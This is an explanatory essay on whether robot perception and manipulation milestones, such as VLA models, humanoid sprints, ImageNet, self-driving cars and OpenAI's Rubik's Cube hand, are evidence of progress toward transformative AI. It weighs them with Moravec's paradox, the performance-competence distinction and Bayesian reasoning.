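# Do milestones in robot perception and manipulation indicate progress toward transformative AI?

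## What are perception and manipulation milestones, and what would make AI transformative?

Robot perception means turning camera, touch or other sensor data into usable information about objects and surroundings. Robot manipulation means changing the position or state of objects by physical contact, usually with a gripper or hand. A milestone in either field is a first or record performance on a stated task in a demonstration, a competition or a benchmark (a fixed test for comparing systems). Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. People often take a robot milestone as a sign that transformative AI is approaching.

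### How a robot picks up a cup

Roboticists commonly divide their field into locomotion, moving the robot itself, and manipulation, moving other things. In *Toward Robotic Manipulation*, Mason (2018) settled on a definition of manipulation as "an agent's control of its environment through selective contact", which includes wiping and painting as well as lifting. Duan (2026) still teaches this definition in a university lecture, *Introduction to Robotics Manipulation*.

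Manipulation is harder for robots than locomotion. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds; a year earlier, the fastest had taken more than 20. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026), which reported the race, explained that it is little evidence of progress toward useful work, because the ground stays put when a robot runs or dances, whereas a pillow, a bag of chips and a glass of water each behave differently when a hand closes on them. Mason's number-one lesson from robotics is that manipulation is hard. This is counterintuitive because almost every human is good at it, and it is an instance of Moravec's paradox.

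Suppose a robot arm with a gripper is told to pick up a cup from a table. Cameras provide images, and sensors measure how far each joint has turned. Perception must turn this data into useful facts, such as which part of the image is the cup, where the cup ends and the table begins, and which way the handle points. Tedrake (2020), in the MIT course notes *Robotic Manipulation*, treats these as separate problems with separate tools, and credits deep learning with removing some of the worst obstacles to perception outside laboratories and factories.

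A policy, which may be an ordinary program or a neural network, then turns what the robot senses into its next movement. Many current robots use a single neural network, called a vision-language-action model (VLA), for both perception and policy. A VLA takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements.

Google's RT-2, the 2023 model that gave VLAs their name, is a simple example of this loop. According to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control*, RT-2 received an image and an instruction and returned a short list of whole numbers that specified where the gripper should go, how it should turn and how far it should open. After the arm moved a few inches, RT-2 received a new image with the same instruction and returned new numbers. One task could take dozens of rounds. If someone nudges a cup halfway through the task, the next image shows its new position and the next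 movement can adjust for it.

The smallest version of RT-2 produced about five actions a second, when fifty would be ideal, and its motions were jerky. Newer models produce movements in batches. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes a VLA that the robotics startup Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. The model takes in up to four camera views and outputs 50 steps at a time. Most of its robots run at 50 steps a second and carry out 15 or 25 steps of a batch before switching to a newer batch, so new images affect the motion roughly two or three times a second.

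Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed without human help under stated conditions. One video of a robot arm lifting a cup can't establish it. Transfer is success on objects, places or tasks not seen in training, such as a mug of another shape or a cluttered counter in a different kitchen.

### Where the policy comes from

Training usually starts with imitation. A person operates the arm by remote control, or teleoperation, and picks up cups while a computer records the images and the commands. For RT-2, Google's workers teleoperated 13 robots over 17 months and recorded more than 130,000 examples of simple tasks. Black, Brown and colleagues, in *π0.5*, a 2025 paper on an earlier Physical Intelligence model, write the goal of such training as

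$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(a_{t:t+H},\,o_t,\,\ell)\sim D}\,\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\ell)$$

$o_t$ is what the sensors deliver at time $t$, $\ell$ is the instruction, $a_{t:t+H}$ is the sequence of movements the operator made next, $D$ is the collection of recorded examples, and $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the policy $\pi$. Training changes $\theta$ to maximize the probability the policy assigns to the operator's movements. The formula does not include whether the cup left the table. A policy that only imitates also has trouble recovering from mistakes, because a small early error puts the gripper somewhere the recordings barely cover, which makes further errors more likely. Some developers therefore add reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries the task itself and training makes the actions that led to success more likely.

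Trial and error is easiest in simulation. This works well for walking, and Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything* reports that basically every company making humanoids now teaches walking that way. Handling objects is harder. In 2017, researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail, and it failed to learn when they rewarded only overall success. With partial rewards for intermediate steps, it learned after 50 hours of training, but its awkward grip probably would not work in reality because the simulator did not model friction perfectly. Roboticists call this mismatch between simulator and world the sim-to-real gap. With 25 human demonstrations, the robot learned a better technique in about six hours. Some groups now combine simulation with human demonstrations. In *Pre-training Visual Dexterity in Simulation* (2026), people teleoperate a simulated robotic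 hand, and the resulting policy then gets further training on real tasks.

This further training, on examples of one task or setting, is called fine-tuning, and the broad first stage is called pretraining. *CLAMP* (2026) is similar to the cup example. Its pretraining used 553,592 episodes across 48 tasks, all generated by running another robot model in a simulator. For fine-tuning, experienced operators recorded 100 demonstrations of putting a real mug on a plate. *CogACT2* (2026) also used far more computing for pretraining than for fine-tuning. Pretraining took about six days on 32 processors (192 processor-days), while fine-tuning typically took one to two days on eight (8 to 16 processor-days).

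VLAs start from a model that has already learned from text and images on the web. This let RT-2 move a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, although she appeared in none of its robot recordings. In the first phase of π0.5's training, only 2.4% of the examples came from mobile robots doing housework, yet the model later cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were absent from its training. VLAs are still specialised models, trained on robot data to control robots. In 2026, researchers also used general-purpose models to control robots.

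It is therefore hard to say what counts as "new" to a model. A cup can be missing from every recording a company made with its own robot while the pretraining data contain thousands of cups. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a plain-language account of the company's model, reports that staff had collected no demonstrations of cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, but after a long search through the training set they found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer.

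### What "transformative" means

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the idea in order to explain a grant-maker's priorities. Transformative AI, on the short definition, is AI that sets off a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Because that leaves much to judgment, Karnofsky added a longer version that any one of these would satisfy:

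- AI that can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI that can perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or over half of all wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology centred on AI that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

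Physical work plainly matters to the item about jobs and wages. How far the other two depend on robots is much less obvious.

The grant-maker, Open Philanthropy, later found that most people who read its definition imagined too small a change, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" sounds similar. Its follow-up note charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change after the first industrial revolution was far larger than the change from the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

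Other writers use "transformative" more loosely, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) tried to clarify its usage in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that all transformative change is practically irreversible but varies in how broad and how extreme it is. They distinguish three levels. Narrowly transformative AI irreversibly changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI also changes the basic measures of human progress and well-being, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

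Only the radical level matches Karnofsky's definition, and the lower levels fall well short of it. Robots that permanently took over warehouse work would be narrowly transformative at most. Robots that spread through the economy as electric motors once did would be transformative by Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition but could still fall short of Karnofsky's.

Both definitions deliberately leave out human-level AI. Human-level AI and related terms compare a machine with a person. For example, high-level machine intelligence means AI that matches or beats a typical person in most occupations. Transformative AI is defined by its consequences, so a system that sped up science enormously would qualify even if it could not manipulate objects. Human-level AI, in turn, might not be transformative, since Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone allow that some people may doubt whether its effects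 would match those of the industrial revolution. Whether robots match human dexterity therefore does not settle how close transformative AI is.

### Three claims that one milestone may be used to support

Writers who cite a robot milestone may have any of these in mind:

- Claim A: AI is becoming more capable in general.
- Claim B: particular manual work will soon be automated.
- Claim C: transformative AI, in Karnofsky's sense, is nearer than it was.

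Karnofsky's essay contains an early argument for the claim about general capability. He asks whether skills such as reading papers, designing experiments and manipulating objects each need their own algorithms, or whether a few broad methods might work for all of them. His evidence for broad methods includes a perception milestone. In a yearly image recognition contest, the best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1%. Casual observers tend to make the claim about manual work instead. Understanding AI found that running and dancing humanoids had created a lot of anxiety about lost jobs, which the robotics experts it interviewed only partly shared.

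A single demonstration shows how far the claims can separate. Physical Intelligence had recorded plenty of laundry folding on a small, light pair of arms and none on a pair of UR5e arms, which are industrial, much heavier and harder to teleoperate. Ai and colleagues put π0.7 in control of the UR5e pair, without fine-tuning, and had it fold shirts. It succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced teleoperators, who also knew the small robot and had never folded a shirt with the large one, succeeded in 80.6%. The model even changed its grip, coming down on the cloth vertically where operators of the small robot often tilted the gripper. (The human figure is for people working through an unfamiliar machine. Somebody folding by hand would do far better.)

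Suppose first that the robot folded the shirts because this way of training lets a model recombine whatever it has learned. AI would then be more generally capable, and the effect should show up in tasks unrelated to cloth. The air fryer test is weak evidence of that. When told only to load a sweet potato, π0.7 did part of the job after a few false starts, and it needed step-by-step spoken coaching to do much better. Laundry jobs could still be safe, since few laundries would buy a machine that fails on one shirt in five. Transformative AI might not be any nearer either. If the main obstacle is, say, that AI can't run a research programme from start to finish, getting better at recombining arm movements wouldn't help with that.

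Or suppose the skill carried over only because folding a shirt is much the same task for any robot arms. We could then infer nothing about cooking, let alone chemistry. A commercial laundry could still record its own linen on its own robots, fine-tune the model and reduce the failure rate until the machines paid for themselves. Folding jobs would then disappear without any gain in general capability, and their wages would be a negligible part of the half of world wages in Karnofsky's definition.

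Robotics milestones could also indicate progress toward transformative AI without indicating progress in general capability, because robots may matter for what they add to other AI. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) argues that current AI systems, however capable, are limited by their need for people to do physical work. If robots could replace most skilled labour, automated factories might build more factories, removing the main historical limit on industrial growth. Ai and colleagues suggest a practical use of their result: skills learned on cheap arms that are easy to teleoperate might transfer to industrial arms, for which demonstrations cost much more to collect. If, hypothetically, this saving cut the wait for self-expanding industry from thirty years to twenty-five, transformative AI would be nearer, though people might still do their own household chores for most of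 that time. General capability need not have risen at all, since only the price of training data would have changed.

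## When does success at one physical task say anything about general ability?

The 8.86-second sprint in Beijing was the robot record for only a day. Robots of the same model, Tiangong Ultra, had run 9.39 seconds three days earlier and ran 8.64 the next day, according to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026). Usain Bolt's human record is 9.58, and the 2025 robot champion took 21.50, as Euronews' *Robots sprint and play football at first world games in Beijing* (2025) reported. Robot dancing improved about as quickly. At China's Spring Festival Gala in 2025, robots walked stiffly across the stage waving handkerchiefs. In February 2026, robots from the Chinese company Unitree did spins, jumps and backflips in time with human performers.

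Success at one physical task may not mean that AI is becoming more capable in general. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI that people, himself included, are bad at judging which robot feats are impressive. Robots can do acrobatics that most humans can't, but picking up a Coke can "turns out to be very, very difficult". If both skills came from one general ability, a robot that can do a backflip should be able to pick up the can easily.

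### Moravec's paradox

By 1965, computers could prove theorems, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, research groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers, and the results came as a shock. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, recalls that the reasoning programs worked about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. The gap remained twenty years later. Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec worked, had chess computers that ranked among the world's top 100 players as long as someone typed in the moves, but robotics could offer only a complex and unreliable machine to move the pieces. Moravec concluded that, in an absolute sense, "reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting", a claim known as Moravec's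 paradox.

Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Seeing and moving kept our ancestors alive for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. Rational thought of the kind used in chess is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and we aren't very good at it. We overlook the older skills because every human and most animals share them. By Moravec's rough estimate, an average computer in 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess or theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perception and movement.

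Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, accepts part of this explanation and revises the rest. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, while the connections in a brain hold something like 100 terabytes. The genome therefore can't store finished skills, and evolution can only have improved the brain's design and how it learns. Erdil expects a skill to be hard to automate if it is old and if being better at it strongly affected survival and reproduction. Grasping objects meets both conditions. Language is too recent, which is consistent with fluent chatbots arriving before capable robots. Erdil wrote after this had happened, though, so it supports his view less than a successful forecast would have. He also argues that the paradox feels odd because we judge a task's difficulty by how much people differ at it, and nearly everyone is equally good at picking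 up cans.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, doubts that Moravec's paradox describes a real pattern. His January 2026 essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, points out that nobody has tested it. A proper test would rate a sample of tasks by how hard each is for people and for machines. Many tasks are easy for both, such as measuring how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, and many others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or identifying hit songs. Researchers rarely discuss either kind, because the easy ones are boring and the hard ones see almost no progress. Anyone who looks only at the remaining tasks, which are easy for one and hard for the other, will find a strong negative correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines. An earlier forum post, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*,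 makes much the same objection but still treats the observation as useful.

The sprint gives Narayanan some support. The best-known version of the paradox, in Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, holds that a one-year-old's mobility is as far beyond computers as a one-year-old's perception. Robots now outrun every human but still have trouble grasping cans. Evolutionary age does not explain this difference, because running and grasping are both ancient skills. The predictable ground under a runner explains it better. Conversation also fits the paradox poorly. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) still listed it among the hardest challenges for machines, shortly before chatbots became fluent.

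I would not reject the paradox entirely on this evidence, because a straight sprint on a flat track involves only a tiny part of what a toddler does when crossing a cluttered room.

How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines, so outrunning Usain Bolt would not show that a robot is close to human-level general ability.

Moravec would have given some robot milestones a lot of weight. He thought that reasoning made up only about a millionth of the problem of building a mind, and he expected robotics to make the fastest progress on the rest, as machines acquired animal abilities a few at a time. But he also wrote that expert systems, neural nets, fuzzy logic and other fashions of the 1980s each produced "simple showcase demonstrations" and then got stuck on real problems.

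### Performance and competence

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called reading too much into such demonstrations the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. As Mitchell recounts, the fallacy is to assume that all work on machine intelligence lies on a single continuum with true AI at the far end, so that any improvement counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward a moon landing. The monkey is nearer the moon, but better climbing will never get it there. Similarly, cutting a sprint from 21.50 seconds to 8.86 is a real improvement, but it doesn't show whether faster running leads to anything else.

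The belief in a continuum is the first of Mitchell's four fallacies. Another is the assumption, contradicted by Moravec's paradox, that what is easy for people is easy for machines. A third is to read too much into names. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programmers who labelled code "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that it understood. Mitchell finds the same habit in the names of benchmarks. Machines outscored people on the General Language Understanding Evaluation without having a general understanding of language. The names of events in robot contests invite the same mistake. The 2026 games included a "restaurant service" event, but a waiter's job includes much more than the event tested. According to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026), robots had to set a microwave timer to five minutes and lost points if they were off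 by more than one minute.

Mitchell's remaining fallacy is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain and could exist without a body. Anyone who agrees with Mitchell that this is a fallacy has some reason to take physical skills more seriously, not less, as evidence about intelligence.

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks explains why people naturally infer too much from a system's success at one task. He distinguishes performance, which is success at a particular task, from competence, which is the wider ability we would expect of a person who succeeded at it. If a stranger gives us good directions, we assume they can also tell us how to pay on the bus. If someone says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee, we assume they know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether anyone can eat one. These assumptions are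 usually right about people, but the image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the caption and could not answer such questions about Frisbees.

The sprint is a good example. A person who could run 100 metres in under nine seconds could surely also stop, but several of the robots, including the champion, crashed into a padded barrier after the finish line. Almost all the robots left on stretchers. ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) reports that Dennis Hong, a professor of mechanical engineering at UCLA, told AP that the fall raised more meaningful questions than the time did, such as whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and carry on after a mistake.

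Part of the gap between performance and competence comes from what Mitchell calls shortcut learning. A system learns statistical associations that give the right answers on its training examples, sometimes for the wrong reasons, and fails when the situation changes. Older robot demonstrations could fail when the lighting changed. Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, told Xinhua that models with enough training data can succeed nearly 100% of the time in controlled settings, but performance can fall sharply when the object or the surroundings change.

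However, the gap Brooks described was specific to the systems of the time. General-purpose models in 2026 can both caption the Frisbee photo and answer his questions about it. For images, researchers have closed much of the gap by building different systems, so one has to assess it separately for each new system.

### When skills share a cause

Dreyfus and Mitchell establish that success at one task does not guarantee wider ability. Such success can still be evidence of wider ability, because two skills may improve together from a common cause. In that case, progress in one is a reason to expect progress in the other.

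Erdil attributes differences in performance between AI systems to computing power, data and algorithms. At least computing power and learning algorithms are useful for many tasks at once. The best example is in Mitchell's own history. Neural networks with many layers had existed since the 1970s, but large datasets, faster chips and better training methods let them scale up around 2010. They then drove advances in image recognition, speech recognition, translation, game playing and protein folding. The jump in image recognition was a sign of wider progress because little about its cause was specific to images.

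Chess went differently. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) explains that chess programs won by searching huge numbers of possible moves, and that strengthening this search brought machines no closer to human competence, even at chess. An outside observer could not have told the two milestones apart by how impressive they were, and would have had to look at the methods.

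Hong says that balance, control, impacts, motor performance and mechanical robustness all become more challenging as speed increases, so the faster sprint suggests that robots improved in these areas. Such improvements should help with other athletic events, and they seem to have done so. The winning standing high jump rose from about 96 centimetres in 2025 to 2.88 metres, according to the Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Underway in Beijing*. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* reports that robots also beat the human records for the 400 and 1,500 metres. The sprint was thus decent evidence about legged athletics, but none of the improvements would help a robot much to predict how a bag of chips will deform when a hand closes on it.

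Spatial reasoning could contribute to success at a wider range of tasks. Brooks complained in 2015 that a program able to label a picture of a baby was useless for working out where a robot should reach to pick the baby up, because it did not represent how parts fit together in space. A later model that did represent where things are and which of them fit inside which would be better at packing a suitcase, and it might also be better at reading a floor plan or checking an engineering drawing. If so, a robot that packed an unfamiliar suitcase well would be weak evidence that its model could do the desk work too. Researchers can test this idea more directly by letting general-purpose models control robots, as some did in 2026.

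### How far one success should move an estimate

Bayes' rule makes the disagreement more precise. In its odds form,

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

Here $H$ is the hypothesis that the methods behind a new robot will also bring large gains on unrelated tasks, and $E$ is the demonstrated success. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of that success if $H$ is true divided by its probability if $H$ is false. If these probabilities are close, the success should hardly change anyone's confidence in $H$.

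The following numbers are purely illustrative. Start with a 20% probability for $H$, so that the odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25.

Suppose a company trains a robot directly on a skill, and the robot succeeds. The probability of success might be 0.9 if the methods are general and 0.8 if they aren't, since plenty of practice on one task usually works either way, as Wang's remark suggests. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, which raises the odds that the methods are general to about 0.28, a probability of about 22%.

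Suppose instead that the robot shows a skill without any training on that task. This is less likely whether or not the methods are general, say 0.5 if they are and 0.1 if they aren't. The likelihood ratio is 5, so the odds rise to 1.25 and the probability that the methods are general rises to about 56%.

A rare success can be weak evidence that the methods behind it are general. Suppose a company would succeed at a very difficult stunt with probability 0.05 if its methods are general and 0.04 if they aren't. Success would raise the probability that its methods are general from 20% to only about 24%. How a robot obtained a skill is therefore better evidence of general ability than how impressive the skill looks.

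Someone who agrees with Dreyfus could accept this arithmetic but start with a much lower probability, such as 1%. The untrained skill would then raise the probability of $H$ to only about 5%. Small pieces of evidence can add up, as optimists might reply, but ten successes with a ratio of 1.125 each would raise 20% to about 45% only if they were independent of each other, both given $H$ and given its absence. Ten videos of skills that one company trained in the same way are far from independent.

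Some roboticists already judge demonstrations by how much preparation they took. At an Nvidia conference in March 2026, several told Understanding AI that the most impressive demonstration was by a startup called Generalist, whose robot took a phone out of its box and put it back. They were impressed mainly by how little work it had taken. The company claimed it had only a handful of days to prepare, and it had not trained the robot in the exhibition hall. Physical Intelligence, by contrast, used 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, a task that a casual viewer might find more impressive.

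Many results fall somewhere in between, and for these it helps to ask which part was new. In π0.7's shirt folding, only the pairing of task and arms was new, so the success was good evidence that a skill can transfer from one robot body to another but much weaker evidence that the model could learn a new kind of skill.

### Hidden training and selected videos

The 56% figure assumes the robot wasn't trained on the skill, which outsiders can seldom check. Even the developer may not know, as with the air fryer episodes in π0.7's training data. Suppose there is a 30% chance, whether or not $H$ is true, that something in the data amounted to direct training. The probability of success is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62 if the methods are general, and 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31 if they aren't. The ratio of these probabilities falls from 5 to 2, which lowers the probability of $H$ from 56%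 to 33%.

When a person is steering a robot, its success at a task is no evidence about its software's general ability, because the person can steer it equally well whether or not the software has any. Human operators were apparently controlling Tesla's Optimus robots when they served drinks at an event in October 2024. The organisers of the Beijing games accounted for teleoperation in their scoring. *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (Tao, 2026) reports that any human intervention in the household contest makes the whole run count as remote control, which carries half the weight.

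Selection is harder to spot because the video can be entirely real. Suppose a company tries ten untrained tasks, with the success probabilities above and independent outcomes, and releases a video if at least one attempt works. It would almost certainly have a video to release if its methods were general, and would have one about 65% of the time if they had no generality. The video is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely if the methods are general, so a viewer who knows about the ten tries should raise their probability of generality from 20% to about 28%.

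The full results would be far more informative than the video. If the robot had succeeded at five of the ten tasks, the probability of $H$ would rise to about 98%. If it had succeeded at only one, the probability would fall below 1%, and the company could still release the same video.

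## What followed earlier milestones that were read as turning points?

Outsiders can only guess how general the methods behind a new robot video are, but they can look up what followed a milestone from ten or twenty years ago. At some point, well-informed people expected large consequences from each of image recognition, self-driving cars and a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube.

### Image recognition and the radiologists

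ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. From 2010, researchers held a yearly contest in which programs sorted its images into 1,000 categories. A program made five guesses per image and failed if none was right. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, then at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network trained on two gaming graphics cards. It got 15.3% of the images wrong, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. A Microsoft team set the 2015 record that Karnofsky cited as better than a trained human. The human figure of 5.1% has fairly little evidence behind it, because it comes from one researcher, Andrej Karpathy, who practised on the categories and then labelled 1,500 images. A second person with less practice got about 12% wrong.

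In 2016 Hinton told a Toronto conference that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Many people remember a more sweeping forecast. *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*, a Deccan Herald profile of Rodney Brooks, says Hinton predicted that radiology would be obsolete in five years, and adds that there are still radiologists.

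Radiologists are doing very well. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress in 2025 that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology positions that year. Radiologists' average pay was about $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, even though American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology by Mousa's count. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic used more than 250 AI models and employed over 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

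Part of the explanation is that a system can perform well on a test without having the competence the test is meant to measure. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues tested networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and found that they often did worse on images from hospitals outside their training data. The networks could also tell almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. If pneumonia is more common in one hospital than another, a network can use that information to predict the disease, but this shortcut doesn't help with X-rays from other hospitals.

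Software that read images perfectly would still leave radiologists with most of their work. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If software took over all of that and nothing else changed, each radiologist could serve about 1.6 times as many patients (1/0.64). Hospitals might then order more scans rather than employ fewer radiologists.

The automation Hinton predicted in radiology did not happen on his timetable. Radiology isn't manual work, but his inference has the same form as claim B, that a milestone means particular jobs will soon be automated.

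Claim A, that AI was becoming more capable in general, held up much better. Layered networks of the 2012 kind transformed much of the field, and the shortcut connections that let Microsoft's 2015 network grow to 152 layers are also a standard part of large language models. Even Brooks, who is no enthusiast, describes language models as built on top of these networks. Evidence for the claim was already available in 2012, when research groups from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM jointly reported that deep networks also reduced errors in speech recognition. Success in a second, unrelated field was better evidence of generality than a few more percentage points of accuracy on photographs would have been.

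Nobody can judge claim C yet, because AI has not caused a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution. If general-purpose models do cause one, the ImageNet contest will have been an early sign of it, and dismissing the contest because radiologists kept their jobs will have been a mistake.

### Self-driving cars

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2004. None finished, and the best covered 7.4 miles of the roughly 142-mile course. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. Sebastian Thrun's Stanford team won $2 million with a time of just under seven hours. In the Urban Challenge of November 2007, vehicles had to drive about 60 miles through a mock town, obeying traffic rules and avoiding other cars. Six finished. Brooks had heard a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987,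 but he thinks people did not see such cars as practical until the 2007 race.

Google started its own project in 2009 under Thrun and hired Chris Urmson from the team that had won in 2007. Understanding AI collected some of the forecasts that followed. In 2015 Urmson, by then head of the project, said in a talk that his elder son, who was 11, could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure that didn't happen. In 2016 Ford promised to mass-produce a car with no steering wheel by 2021. John Zimmer, the president of Lyft, expected autonomous cars to provide most of Lyft's rides within five years, and said owning a car would "go the way of the DVD" by 2025.

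Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021, and Ford's self-driving venture, Argo AI, closed in 2022. These setbacks were typical of the industry. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces a list of twenty forecasts that industry executives had made by 2017. None of the eighteen that were due by the end of 2025 came true.

Urmson's forecast deserves more credit than Ford's. In October 2020, roughly a year later than he had hoped, Waymo (the company that grew out of Google's project) opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. He was nearly right about when a car could carry paying passengers without a driver, but badly wrong about how quickly this would spread, since teenagers almost everywhere else still needed a licence.

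The time from demonstration to service depends heavily on where one starts and stops counting:

| Demonstration | Years until public driverless rides in suburban Phoenix (2020) | Years until anyone could ride in San Francisco (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway driving near Munich, 1987 | 33 | 37 |
| DARPA desert race, 2005 | 15 | 19 |
| DARPA Urban Challenge, 2007 | 13 | 17 |
| Google's first road tests, 2009 | 11 | 15 |

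In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson says that Waymo was on the roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride in San Francisco until 2024. He attributes the 15-year delay to the time it takes to make a system reliable.

By late 2026 Waymo was a real business. It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) puts the national total at more than half a million a week. At that rate Waymo would give about 26 million rides a year, around 3% of the 828 million that Lyft reported for 2024. Its cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026).

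Waymo's reported safety record is impressive. Over 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The human figure is adjusted upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment it would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off were also 82% less frequent, and that measure depends much less on whether the Waymo car was carrying anyone who could be injured. An independent study of about 50 million miles also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, 1.28 per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

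Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars ran into trouble in November. Three of them drove into a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere the same day. According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), the company said that the construction zone encounters had caused no collisions or injuries, and the state said that similar incidents had occurred in May. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, this was Waymo's second freeway halt of the year. Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo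 pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) reports that freeway driving had been available in only five of the company's 13 operating areas.

Rare situations, such as roadworks and police traffic breaks, make freeways the weak point for self-driving cars, even though a car drove itself on one in 1987 and city streets look much harder. A demonstration on an ordinary day would probably never include such situations.

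Waymo also still depends on people. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, its cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The software can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a remote worker a request for confirmation. So many requests came in at once that workers answered late, and stationary cars blocked junctions.

Claim B therefore came true for driving, but years later than predicted and so far only for a small share of rides. I see little support here for claim A. Winning a desert race took good sensors, mapping and route planning, which did little for language or science. Self-driving cars mostly borrowed advances from other areas of AI, such as the neural networks that had succeeded on photographs. Claim C gets no more support than claim A, since robotaxis alone would be narrowly transformative at most.

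### The hand that solved a Rubik's Cube

In October 2019 OpenAI released a video of a five-fingered robot hand solving a Rubik's Cube. The neural network that moved the fingers had been trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, with what OpenAI put at about 13,000 years of practice. The simulator kept changing properties such as friction and the size of the cube, and it widened the range of changes as the network improved. OpenAI called this method automatic domain randomization and intended it to produce a policy robust enough to handle the real world as one more variation. The hand kept working, though less well, when researchers put a rubber glove on it or prodded the cube with a toy giraffe.

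The network relied on an existing program, Kociemba's algorithm, to solve the puzzle by choosing which face to turn next. Cameras tracked the cube's position, but in the best-performing setup, sensors inside the cube supplied the angles of its faces.

The hand succeeded in 20% of attempts on the hardest scrambles, which need 26 turns, and in 60% of attempts on scrambles that need 15. OpenAI made only ten attempts at each difficulty, so the 20% is two successes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56%.

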